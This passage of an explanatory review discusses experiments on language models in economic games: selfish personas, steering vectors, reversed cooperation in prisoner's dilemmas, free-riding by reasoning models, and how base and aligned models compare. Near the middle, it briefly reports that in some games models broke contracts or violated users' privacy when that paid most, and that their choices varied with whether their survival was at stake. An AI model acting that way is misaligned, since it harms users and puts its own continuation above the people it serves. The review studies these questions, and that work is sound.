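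Zhang and colleagues anticipated this with a *placebo test*, which uses tasks that a real effect on generosity should not change. They applied the vector to three short puzzles with numerical answers, including one in which a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. Steering had a negligible effect on the answers, which is evidence against a general shift in all numbers. But the puzzles have correct answers, and steering that changes an open choice about money may be too weak to change an answer the model gives with high probability. A dictator game that asks for the amount kept would be a better check, because greater generosity would then mean a smaller number.

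### Where the features came from

Even if the features do represent fairness, the experiment can't show whether they came from human text, alignment training or both. Patching only reveals what a feature does in the finished model.

Comparing the model with its base version, which Meta has also published, could help show where these features and their influence come from. If the base model had the same features and they influenced its choices in the same way, human text would be enough to explain both. If it had the features but they had little influence, alignment training would have given an existing idea of fairness more control over the answer. If it lacked the features, alignment training would be their likely source. The comparison isn't quite straightforward, because a base model may treat "You are a selfish decision maker" as the opening of a story.

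A single model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) also cannot show what happens in larger ones. The four models Horton and colleagues tested might lack these features, or a sufficiently explicit instruction might override them.

### Greedy agents that settle for less

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* seems to give a clear example of models failing to be selfish. The researchers assigned greedy, fair or selfless personas to pairs of agents and had them bargain over $10. In this version of the ultimatum game, the proposer can make up to five offers, and both players get nothing only if the fifth is refused. Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, played a total of 2,700 games.

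The researchers expected greedy proposers to keep at least 70% of the money, but on average these proposers ended up with 60–64%. The paper suggests that fine-tuning for cooperation may keep the agents from acting as selfishly as their persona requires.

The shortfall, however, compares a 70% norm for the proposer's opening offer with the 60–64% that remained after bargaining. At the opening, greedy agents chose a strategy labelled greedy or very greedy in 896 of 899 games, and the amounts matched the labels. The three remaining offers, which the agents labelled fair, missed the norm by $1.93 more than the greedy offers did and by $2.00 more than the very greedy ones. If those three were even splits, each was $2 short of the required $7, so the greedy offers fell short by about 7 cents on average and the very greedy ones did not fall short.

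So the agents started with greedy offers and conceded more later. A self-interested player may well do the same, because by the fifth round a proposer whose opponent has refused four offers has good reason to expect another refusal, and would rather get $5 than nothing.

In a smaller test of newer models, with ten games per condition, Claude Opus 4.8 as a greedy proposer ended with half of the money against fair and greedy responders. The paper's text says it proposed a 50–50 split, but the accompanying results show that its opening offers met the 70% norm and that agreement came in the fifth round or just before. Against a selfless responder, it kept about 90% and settled at once. The opening offers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 nano also met the norm in every greedy condition.

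The share Gemini kept as a greedy proposer depended heavily on the other player. Without a reasoning step, it kept 85% against selfless responders and needed 1.4 rounds on average. When the prompt asked both agents to reason about their own and each other's beliefs and intentions, its share fell to 55% and the games took 3.7 rounds. Its opening offers were still greedy, but the selfless responders departed from their persona by refusing offers of 40% or less, which the researchers had expected them to accept, and Gemini then adapted.

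In the paper's main regression, greedy proposers' opening offers miss their norm by about 62 cents more than fair proposers' offers miss theirs. The result reversed when the researchers tried a looser standard, under which a fair proposer may keep anything between 30% and 70%. This should have made fair proposers look better, but they came out about $1.20 worse than greedy ones. The score may have measured the distance to the edge of the permitted range even for offers inside it. An even split would then get a penalty of $2, because it is $2 from either edge, and a greedy proposer who keeps $8 would get a penalty of $1 for being greedier than necessary. This explanation is a guess, because a correction from October 2026 describes the same error but reports that it affected only a different analysis.

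That correction also withdrew an earlier claim that greedy proposers came closer to human norms when they departed from their persona. The original analysis had compared real offers with combinations of persona and strategy that never occurred.

The study includes no base models to test whether cooperative fine-tuning is responsible, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes, such as the text the models learned from. The results also fit the fine-tuning explanation poorly. If fine-tuning made the agents reluctant to act selfishly, this should appear in the first offer and against opponents who don't resist, but the newer models were at their greediest in those situations. Fine-tuning might still make proposers concede too quickly or responders refuse too quickly, but either effect would look like ordinary bargaining in the final split.

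The selfless persona produced some odder behaviour. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 with this persona bargained without a reasoning step, one offered the entire $10 and the other refused it until the last round, so both nearly ended up with nothing.

### Five degrees of selfishness

In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) made the instruction progressively stronger. They based five personas on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how far someone puts their own interests ahead of other people's, even at others' expense. The measure is meant to capture what traits such as narcissism and psychopathy have in common. The mildest persona rarely harms others and values fairness over personal gain. The most extreme ruthlessly pursues its own interests and may enjoy other people's suffering.

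The researchers gave these descriptions to 17 open models in a one-round ultimatum game with €40. The proposer could offer an even split or keep €32 and offer €8. With the mildest persona, the models chose the even split 91% of the time. That share fell to 77% at the second level, 42% at the third and 17% at the fifth.

The direction matches human behaviour. In data from an earlier experiment with 4,166 people, about half of whom were proposers, the share of fair offers fell from 90% among those with the lowest scores to 34% among the highest scorers. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that models are oversensitive to the personality prompt, because the models' decline is 34% steeper than people's. But the most extreme description is probably more extreme than most of the people in the highest-scoring group. One would expect a steeper decline if the personas cover a wider range than the people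 do.

The prompt also nearly tells the model which option to choose. It ends with an example of the required format, in which a player chooses the even split and explains that a low Dark Factor makes them value fairness. A model can infer from this that a high score calls for the other option. The example may have made the decline steeper, and repeating the test without it would show whether it did and by how much.

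The 17 models reacted very differently, which the averages don't show. Every model made fewer fair offers as the persona grew more selfish, but in some the relation was barely noticeable, while others switched abruptly from always fair to always selfish. Across all conditions, fair offers ranged from 2% of choices for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 86% for Llama 3.2 and Dolphin 3. Those two and a small DeepSeek model still made fair offers more than half the time when playing the most ruthless persona.

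An even split in an ultimatum game does not necessarily mean that a model has failed to follow a selfish persona. Trying to keep €32 is better on average than a certain €20 only if the responder accepts more than 62.5% of the time (20/32). In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assume, only 30% of responders would accept a fifth of the money, so a selfish proposer would do better to offer half. Ferraz and colleagues report that 81% of the real responders accepted, which would make the unequal offer more profitable. However, they write in some places that people with high scores accept unfair offers more readily, and in others that such people reject them more often. Until that inconsistency is resolved, the 81% figure is also hard to rely on.

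A more extreme selfish persona doesn't always make a model more likely to choose the higher payoff. A responder who cares only about money should always take the €8, but acceptance rose from 69% with the mildest persona to 92% with the middle one, then fell to 75% with the most extreme. The middle description mentions maximising one's own utility, which is a good reason to accept. The most extreme one describes an entitled person who may enjoy hurting others, and such a person might gladly give up €8 to deprive someone else of €32.

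The study's condition without a persona isn't a clean measure of the models' default behavior either, because the models were told to consider only expected acceptance and payoff, which is close to an instruction to act in their own interest.

### Wording, answer format and model

The four studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Most selfish instruction | Possible answers | Models | Result |
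|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horton and colleagues | Cares only about its own payoff | Two allocations | Four, from GPT-4o to Llama-3-70B | Almost always the higher payoff for itself |
| Zhang and colleagues | A "selfish decision maker" | Any whole number of dollars | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gives away 22.1% |
| *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* | A greedy persona | Offers over up to five rounds | Six, plus four newer ones | Greedy opening offers, but the original six settle at 60–64% |
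| Ferraz and colleagues | A paragraph about a ruthless person | Two divisions, with a veto | 17 open models | Fair offer 17% of the time |

The wording of the instruction probably explains part of the difference between Horton's result and Zhang's, since "selfish" allows some giving and "You only care about your own payoff" does not. Ferraz and colleagues come closest to testing this. They changed the persona but kept the game and the options fixed, and stronger descriptions sharply reduced fair offers. Zhang and colleagues compared only single adjectives with each other. None of the studies gave a model both the adjective and the "only care" line in the same game.

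None of them compared answer formats either, though there is good reason to think the format matters. A choice between two options shows which one a player prefers, but not by how much. In the Heidelberg game without the veto, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives the even split a utility of 20, and keeping €32 while the other player gets €8 a utility of 32 − 24b. The unequal division is worth 32 to a player with b = 0 and still worth 22.4 to a player with b = 0.4, who minds inequality a good deal, so both choose it and look completely selfish. When the amount is open, a model that favors itself without ignoring the other player can name a figure in between, as Llama did. If Llama had to choose between giving $0 and giving $50, the same preference might lead it to give $0 nearly every time.

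Having only two options doesn't guarantee selfish answers, however. Three of the Heidelberg models had only two options and still mostly chose the fair one under the most ruthless persona. The veto may have given them a reason to be fair, but all 17 models faced it.

The choice of model matters, and the Heidelberg study tested this directly by giving every model the same prompts. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the Gemma model that almost never made a fair offer has about 1 billion parameters and the DeepSeek model that stayed mostly fair has 1.5 billion. Ferraz and colleagues also varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. This changed the rate of fair offers by only about 4 percentage points on average, so random sampling is unlikely to be the cause of the differences.

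The experiments also gave the models different opportunities to reason. Llama had to reply with only a number, and the Heidelberg models had to state their decision before justifying it. Only the bargaining experiment compared agents with and without a reasoning step, and there the step affected both players, so its effect on a single selfish decision is unknown.

A fairly small experiment could separate the effect of wording from that of format. It would test both instructions, "selfish" and "only care about your own payoff", on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on one of the models that followed the instruction in Horton and colleagues' study. Each model would respond to each instruction twice, once by naming an amount and once by choosing between two options. If Llama gave nothing whenever it was given the "only care" instruction, the word "selfish" would explain the $22. If it gave nothing only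 when it had two options, the open format would explain it. If it shared in all four conditions while the other model kept everything, the difference would lie in the models.

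## Selfish instructions in repeated games

A selfish player who will meet the same partner again has a reason to cooperate, because the partner can respond in later rounds. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than a gift in a dictator game.

### When cooperation pays a selfish player

In a prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of prizes, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does.

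In a ten-round version of the game, the other player either always defects or plays *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. The table gives a player's total penalty for three ways of playing.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in every round | 54 | 60 |
| Cooperate in every round | 20 | 100 |
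| Play tit-for-tat, but defect in round ten | 18 | 64 |

Against tit-for-tat, the best plan is to cooperate nine times and defect at the end, when the partner can no longer retaliate. A selfish player doesn't need much confidence in the partner to try this. If p is the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat, the average penalty is 54p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 6p points for constant defection and 18p + 64(1 − p) = 64 − 46p for the plan in the last row. The plan has the lower average penalty whenever p is above 0.1. Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number doesn't change this threshold.

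But if both players are selfish and both know it, each expects the other to defect in round ten whatever happens. Neither then gains by cooperating in round nine, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. In theory, then, a selfish model might cooperate nine times or never, depending on what it expects from its partner.

The last round is more informative. Against a partner who is about to cooperate, defecting cuts a player's penalty from 2 points to 0 but raises the partner's from 2 to 10. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, that gap of 10 gives defecting a utility of −10b, while cooperating has a utility of −2. A player whose b is above 0.2 therefore cooperates even in the last round, while a selfish player defects. A cooperation rate averaged over all ten rounds mostly reflects the first nine, in which fair and selfish players may behave identically.

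### Two short personas and 200,000 decisions

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the pirate study, had five commercial models play this game against copies of themselves. The models are recent, but three are their developers' smaller versions. The journal *Interface Focus* has accepted the paper, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*.

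The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, lists the penalties for choosing "Option A" or "Option B", gives the number of rounds as ten and instructs the agent to minimise its own total penalty. Another line assigns a persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Neither agent learns the other's persona. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompt in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They tested four pairings of personas and repeated each condition ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

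The table gives the *persona effect*, the cooperation rate of agents with the cooperative persona minus that of agents with the selfish persona, in percentage points. A positive number means that agents with the cooperative persona cooperated more often, as one would expect.

| Model | Largest penalty is 1 or less | Largest penalty is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −22.2 | +20.7 |
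| GPT-5.4 Nano (OpenAI) | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | +57.7 | +68.0 |

With the larger penalties, Claude and Gemini 3.5 cooperated more under the cooperative persona than under the selfish one, GPT showed no clear difference, and Qwen and Grok cooperated much less. With the smallest penalties, all five main models cooperated more under the selfish persona. The sixth model, Gemini 3.1, cooperated more under the cooperative persona at every penalty size. Han and colleagues report its results only in their supplement because Google had labelled that version a preview, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

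Qwen responded strongly to the persona, but in the wrong direction. Over all scales, it cooperated 79.8% of the time with the selfish persona and only 7.2% of the time with the cooperative one. A general preference for fairness from alignment training could explain the first figure but not the second. Looking only at the selfish agents could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

The design also has no condition without a persona, so it can't show how much of a gap comes from the "selfish" persona and how much from the "cooperative" one. Every agent was told to minimise its own penalty, so even the cooperative agents had a self-interested goal.

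### Changing the size of the penalties

All five models changed how often they cooperated when the penalties were scaled, although multiplying every penalty by the same factor doesn't change the best choices for a player who cares only about penalties. Grok cooperated 27.4% of the time with the smallest penalties and 91.0% with penalties of 0, 4, 12 and 20, while Claude's and Qwen's rates varied by less than 10 percentage points across the ten scales. The individual models' rates varied by 24.9 points on average, but their combined average varied by only 15.4 points because the models often moved in opposite directions.

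Language also changed the size of the effect. Across the ten scales, Grok's cooperation rate varied by 85.5 percentage points in English, and Qwen's varied by 8.3 percentage points in French.

These swings are hard to describe as changes in a model's fairness, and the games don't look much like the strategic cooperation in the calculation above. Han and colleagues measured how much an agent's choice depended on its partner's last move and how much on its own. Perfect tit-for-tat would score 1 for the partner's move and 0 for its own. Claude scored 0.24 and 0.29, Grok 0.19 and 0.69, and Qwen −0.10 and 0.75. All five models relied more on their own last move than on their partner's, so they tended to repeat themselves, though Claude's two scores were close.

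Some of that repetition may come only from pooling different conditions. If one persona makes an agent cooperate in every round and the other makes it defect in every round, the agent's last move predicts its next one in the pooled data without influencing it. Either way, reciprocity explains little of what Qwen and Grok did, since in about 60% of their games the agent made the same choice in all ten rounds.

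### Cooperative with whom?

Han and colleagues think the most likely explanation for Qwen's and Grok's behavior is that the prompt doesn't specify whether a cooperative suspect helps the accomplice or the interrogator. A suspect who "cooperates" in a police interrogation usually helps the police, and models that read the word this way would betray their partner by being "cooperative". The researchers offer this as an interpretation and do not claim it is the cause.

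The story doesn't always have this effect. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) developed the prompts that Han's team later used and tested them on four older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Agents with the selfish persona exploited those with the cooperative one, and pairs of selfish agents mostly defected. The same adjectives in the same story therefore worked roughly as intended, so if the ambiguity is the cause, it must affect some models more than others.

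The ambiguity alone also can't explain why the size of the penalties matters. The story was the same at every scale, yet Claude's persona effect jumped from −23.2 points when the largest penalty was 1 to +20.6 when it was 2.5. Han and colleagues suggest that changing the numbers may change how much weight a model gives them relative to the surrounding text. Perhaps models rely mostly on the story when the numbers are tiny, and more of them then take "cooperative" to mean helping the police. But one would expect the effect to change gradually if the weight did, and Claude's persona effect was still +21.1 when the largest penalty was 10,000.

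Misreading the penalties as rewards would also make the personas appear reversed. If the numbers were points to win, Option B would always earn more, with 10 instead of 6 against Option A and 2 instead of 0 against Option B. But two players who both chose A would get 6 points each, while two who both chose B would get only 2, so the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma with the options swapped. A model that made this mistake could follow its persona perfectly, and the researchers would still record a selfish agent as cooperating and a cooperative one as defecting.

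Two of the five prompts could easily cause this mistake. The Chinese and Arabic versions describe the outcomes as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward, an error Han and colleagues kept so that their prompts would match the earlier study. They warn that it limits comparisons between languages. It may also have affected Grok's persona results. When the penalties were ten times their original size, Grok cooperated in almost every round in English, French and Vietnamese, so neither persona can have made much difference in those languages. Nearly all of the 20.6-point reversal at that scale must have come from Chinese and Arabic.

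The faulty wording can explain only part of these results, however. When the penalties were a hundred times their original size, Grok's reversal was 51.5 points, and Chinese and Arabic can have contributed at most 32 of them, given its cooperation rates in those languages. Qwen's reversal was 67.9 points even with these larger penalties, whereas a complete reversal in two of the five languages, with no effect in the others, would average 40. The wording is also the same at every scale, so it can't by itself make the effect change sign.

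Small numbers might lead to the same misreading in any language. Numbers between 0 and 1 are often probabilities or scores, for which higher is usually better, and a penalty of 2.5 can't be a probability. This is a guess, but it would fit the sudden change in Claude and Gemini. The number of decimal places matters less, at least for Gemini 3.5. In a small control, writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation rate by about 1 point, while making them ten times larger changed it by 9.6 points.

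Two changes to the prompt would help to separate these explanations. Making the players two traders, for example, should remove the reversal if the police story causes it, and turning the numbers into prizes should remove it if the models are misreading penalties. Buscemi and colleagues replaced the interrogation with a plane crash whose survivors decide whether to hunt together, and described the outcomes in words, such as starvation. Overall cooperation stayed high, but that doesn't show whether the personas had a different effect. When asked, the models also recognised the new story as a prisoner's dilemma, so they may have been relying on what they had read about the game.

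An instruction such as "You care only about your own total penalty" would avoid the double meaning of "cooperative" because it specifies the quantity that matters. It would not help a model that treats a larger penalty as better.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

*Reasoning models* work through a problem at length before they answer, so one might expect them to be better at finding the selfish choice. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a public goods game with seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent got 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common pool. The pool grew by 60% and its members shared it equally. When all seven were in one pool, an agent got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributed.

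Each round began with a choice between two groups. Members of only one group could spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. The prompt stated no goal, so the experiment measures default behaviour rather than obedience to a self-interest instruction.

| Model | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
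| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The first four are chat models, which answer without a long reasoning stage, and each contributed more on average than any reasoning model. People in the experiment on which Piedrahita and colleagues based their game contributed 18.3. The clearest free-rider was o1-mini, whose stated reason for giving nothing in the group without sanctions was that this maximised its own payoff. But copies of o1-mini earned about 40 tokens a round on average, compared with 47 for Llama and 48 for GPT-4o.

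The results are weaker evidence that reasoning itself makes models less cooperative. Asking o3-mini to reason harder raised its average contribution from 9.3 to 12.6, although its rate of free-riding also rose. The high-effort version and o1-preview were each run only once because of the cost. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differ from the chat models in other ways besides reasoning. OpenAI has since replaced all of them, so the results describe early reasoning models.

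High contributions don't necessarily indicate fairness here either. In a group of seven where the others contribute, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens gains 20 × (1 − 1.6/7), or about 15.4 tokens, compared with contributing everything. Each punishment token takes 1 token from the sender and 3 from the target. If each of the other six agents sends one, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, so a selfish agent that expects this should contribute.

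In one explanation, Llama wrote that its contribution might affect others' rewards and punishments. It also wrote that contributing would raise its own payoff, which is false unless its contribution changes what the others do. Llama may therefore have contributed partly because of self-interested reasoning and partly because of this mistake. The threat of punishment was not very strong in practice, since every model gave more rewards than punishments.

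### Helping strangers when it doesn't pay

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, gave each agent the explicit goal of maximising its own long-term payoff. In their *donation game*, a donor can pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. No two players meet twice, and each player alternates between giving and receiving. Donors therefore get nothing back from the people they help, and can gain from helping only if others help them because of their reputation.

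Suppose the players spread gossip about who has helped, everyone reports truthfully, and donors refuse anyone with a record of refusing. Helping costs c now and earns b when the player next receives. Players value the next round at a fraction γ (gamma) of the present one, so helping pays if γb is at least c, or

γ ≥ c/b

If helping costs $1 and is worth $5 to the recipient, a selfish player should help whenever γ is at least 0.2, provided the game has no fixed end. If players know which round is last, the backwards argument from the prisoner's dilemma applies, and selfish players never help. They also have no reason to help in an endless game without gossip, because strangers can't find out what they did.

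In the endless game without gossip, a self-interested agent should therefore refuse to help every time. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick did so, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. These are all chat models, so Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that chat models "often" cooperate too much fits some of them much better than others. Maverick's refusals are consistent with its behavior in the dictator game, where it offered almost nothing as Player A.

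Zhu and colleagues also found that reasoning models tended to follow the incentives, refusing when nobody could learn what they had done and cooperating when gossip made a good reputation valuable. They present this as a correction to the claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative, but the two studies are easier to reconcile than that suggests. In the public goods game, o1-mini mostly chose the group without sanctions, where free-riding is the selfish choice. The donation game adds a situation in which cooperating is the selfish choice, and its agents are told what to maximise. A model that calculates its own advantage would therefore free-ride in the public goods game but cooperate in the donation game when its reputation is at stake.

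*LLMs as Machini Moralis* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) also reports this contrast. In economic games, GPT-4o cooperated excessively and responded little to changes in incentives, while o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff.

Giving models a moral reason to cooperate doesn't make their behaviour uniform either. In some prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, the most profitable choice involves breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. No model tested in these games has acted morally throughout, and the more capable ones have not generally behaved better. Their choices have varied with the game, the moral setting, the opponent's behaviour and whether the agent's survival was at stake.

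### What this means for post-training

*Post-training* is everything developers do to a model after the base stage, including alignment training. To produce a reasoning model, developers typically add training that rewards correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. There is no obvious reason why this would make a model favour an even split, but it may make the model better at working out which choice earns the most.

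Post-training therefore does not always make models fairer. The same company post-trained both GPT-4o and o1-mini, yet one contributed well over twice as much as the other. Lu and colleagues propose fine-tuning a model on artificial examples to give it chosen economic preferences, including one based only on the model's own payoff.

The narrower claim that alignment training makes a model fairer than its base version could still be true. None of these experiments tests it, because none compares a model before and after that training. Han and colleagues suggest making this comparison to find out whether post-training caused the reversed personas.

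## What alignment training adds

A before-and-after comparison of alignment training uses the same instructions for both versions of a model. Each version plays once with no motive and once with an instruction to act in its own interest, which gives four results to compare.

Zhang and colleagues measured two of the four results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave an average of $46.40 without the word "selfish" and $22.10 with it. The other two results would come from Meta's base version. If the base version's gifts also fell from about $46 to about $22, the sharing must come from something other than alignment training. If they fell to $5, training made the model follow the instruction less. If they hardly fell at all, training taught the model to follow it, with partial success.

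### Running the comparison

A base model can't be relied on to answer the same question. Zhang and colleagues ask for "ONLY an integer" in their prompt, and a base model might continue it with another line of instructions. Shapira and colleagues, who compared base and aligned models on a large scale, ended each prompt partway through an answer, so that the natural continuation was a decision such as "accept" or "reject". When they replaced that ending with a bare "Answer:", the probability that base models gave to valid decisions dropped from about 90% to below 10%.

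Each stage of alignment training also starts from the model that the previous stage produced. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on examples of good answers. A later stage may use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a design that can separate the effects of these stages. Every model goes through SFT, then either stops or continues with DPO, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. The training material is balanced between two opposing groups until the final stage, so a clear preference in the finished model should come mostly from that stage.

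Few studies of self-interested play seem to compare a model before and after alignment training, and claims about that training often rest on weaker evidence. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* attributes GPT-4o's behaviour under greedy-proposer prompts to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Its evidence is that the results were similar when another model reworded the prompts. This makes an accident of phrasing less likely, but every version went to the same trained model, so the behaviour could equally come from the text GPT-4o learned from before RLHF.

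*M-CARE* (2026) concludes the opposite, that cooperation is not purely a product of RLHF, because some models cooperate more than others. Copies of Mistral 7B cooperated with each other in every round of ten matches, while copies of Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 52.8% of rounds. But these models differ in much more than their RLHF, and *M-CARE* itself notes that comparing base and trained versions would isolate RLHF's contribution.

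### Seven model families before and after training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of open-weight models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, in three versions: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after a further stage of preference or reward training. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt set long-run points as the goal and gave a 99% chance of another round after each one. This prompt is close to a self-interest instruction, although it doesn't assign a selfish character.

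The table shows how often the models chose the cooperative action when they could see the last forty rounds. The percentages are averages over the seven families and the four payoff levels that the paper reports for each game.

| Game | Cooperative action | Base | After SFT | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to a shared pool | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Common resource | Take less from a shared stock | 65 | 31 | 23 |
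| Donation | Pay to benefit two other players | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer | Pay for a benefit that everyone receives | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance | Join a project that needs enough members | 87 | 76 | 78 |

The trained models cooperated less than the base models in all five games except the *traveller's dilemma*, so alignment training doesn't always make models more cooperative. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount and the lower claimant gets a bonus. Both do well if both claim a lot, but each gains by claiming slightly less than the other. The trained models made higher claims than the base models in this game, so training didn't make them uniformly more competitive either.

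Alignment training also did not make the models better at earning points. In a donation game where each player starts the round with 2 points, a donor might give up 0.6 points so that each of two other players gains 0.6. Each player then ends with 2 points if nobody donates and 2.6 if everyone does. At the average cooperation rates for this ratio of benefit to cost, base models would end with about 2.32 points and the fully trained ones with 2.05. Liu and colleagues confirm that both trained versions earned less on average than the base version in the donation and public goods games. A selfish player who expected many more rounds would have tried to keep cooperation going.

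The base models' results are difficult to interpret as kindness. In the donation game they cooperated between 53% and 54% of the time, nearly the same as a coin toss, whether the other players together gained 2.4 points or 1.1 for each point a donor gave up. Their rates in the volunteer and assurance games are too high to be chance, so the base models did distinguish between games, but in most games they reacted much less to the size of the payoffs than the trained models did.

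Trained models also reacted more to earlier rounds. When Liu and colleagues let the players see forty previous rounds instead of two, cooperation across the six two-option games fell by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 after SFT and 11 after the further stage. This may be because trained models stop cooperating after a partner defects and are slow to resume, so one defection leads to others. Most of the change came with SFT, before any training on preferences or rewards.

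A short experiment can give a different impression of the further stage of training than a long one. In a single decision with no history, this stage raised contributions to the public good by 8.6 points over SFT, but the advantage disappeared in repeated play with a long history. In the volunteer game, a small advantage became a deficit of about 7 points, and the change went in the same direction in all seven families.

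None of the versions behaved like a player who cares only about points. Liu and colleagues gave them invented histories of the public goods game and told them the current round was the last. Contributing in the last round always leaves the contributor with fewer points, yet the models contributed 74% of the time, averaged over the three stages of training. When the histories came from real games, the two trained versions contributed only about 35% of the time in the last round, so how often they contributed depended heavily on the history they were shown.

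These results come from small models, and one of the seven families specialises in mathematics, so its last stage isn't typical alignment training. Individual stages can also have opposite effects. In the one family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, reinforcement learning for following instructions came after RLHF and raised cooperation again, in both single decisions and repeated games.

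### Which version predicts people better

Shapira and colleagues tested far more models, 120 pairs of a base and an aligned version from the same developer, but they tested how well the models predicted people's choices rather than how the models themselves played. They scored each model by the correlation between its predicted probabilities and people's actual choices, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. They then counted how often each version scored higher than the other in its pair.

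The 10,050 human decisions came from four kinds of multi-round game. In the bargaining game, players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value with every delay. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whatever the product's quality. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers and can leave to deal with someone else. The fourth kind, matrix games, consists of the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

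| What people decided | Base version better | Aligned version better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| First round of bargaining | 32 | 61 |
| First round of persuasion | 23 | 30 |
| First round of negotiation | 33 | 39 |

Over the four kinds of repeated game, the base version predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. (The total is below 480 because Shapira and colleagues left out pairs in which either version gave too little probability to valid answers or neither predicted people even moderately well.) The aligned version predicted better in most comparisons for one-shot games, lotteries and the first rounds of the longer games, when there was no history to take into account.

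The gap between base and aligned models can be large. In the pair that includes Zhang's Llama, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions in bargaining, while the aligned version had a correlation of −0.03, which is no better than guessing. Even 0.45 is only a moderate correlation, so a base model can outperform its aligned version without simulating people accurately.

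Shapira and colleagues checked whether the prompt format favoured the base models and found that it didn't explain the result. Base models still won about five times as often as aligned ones when both received plain text, and also when both received the chat format that only the aligned models had trained on. The 120 pairs are not fully independent, since 32 of them are versions of Qwen and some pairs share a model, but the effect appears in every large model family.

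Telling both versions to maximise personal gain barely changed the gap between them. With that prompt, the base version predicted people better in 100 comparisons and the aligned version in 6, compared with 101 to 5 without a persona. With a persona that values fairness, the count was 98 to 4. These figures cover only bargaining and negotiation, and the people being predicted had received no such instruction. The figures don't show whether the aligned models became more selfish, or whether they followed the persona less closely than the base models did.

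A model can follow a selfish instruction well and still predict people badly. In Horton and colleagues' dictator games, Llama-3-70B made the choices its selfish persona called for. In Shapira and colleagues' bargaining game, the aligned version of the same model had a correlation of −0.36 with people's choices, so it tended to favour acceptance where people refused, and vice versa.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment gives models a *normative bias*, a tendency to predict what people should do instead of what they do. The selective pattern supports part of this, because training that simply damaged the models' knowledge should also have made them worse at one-shot games and lotteries. But "normative" sometimes refers to answers that human raters approve of, such as cooperating and sharing, and in the one-shot games it refers to the game-theoretic equilibrium. Aligned models' predictions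 matched that equilibrium more closely than base models' (an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28). The two meanings conflict in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where raters would presumably approve of cooperation but the equilibrium is to defect. The one-shot results are therefore evidence that training moves models towards textbook answers, but little evidence about whether it makes them fairer.

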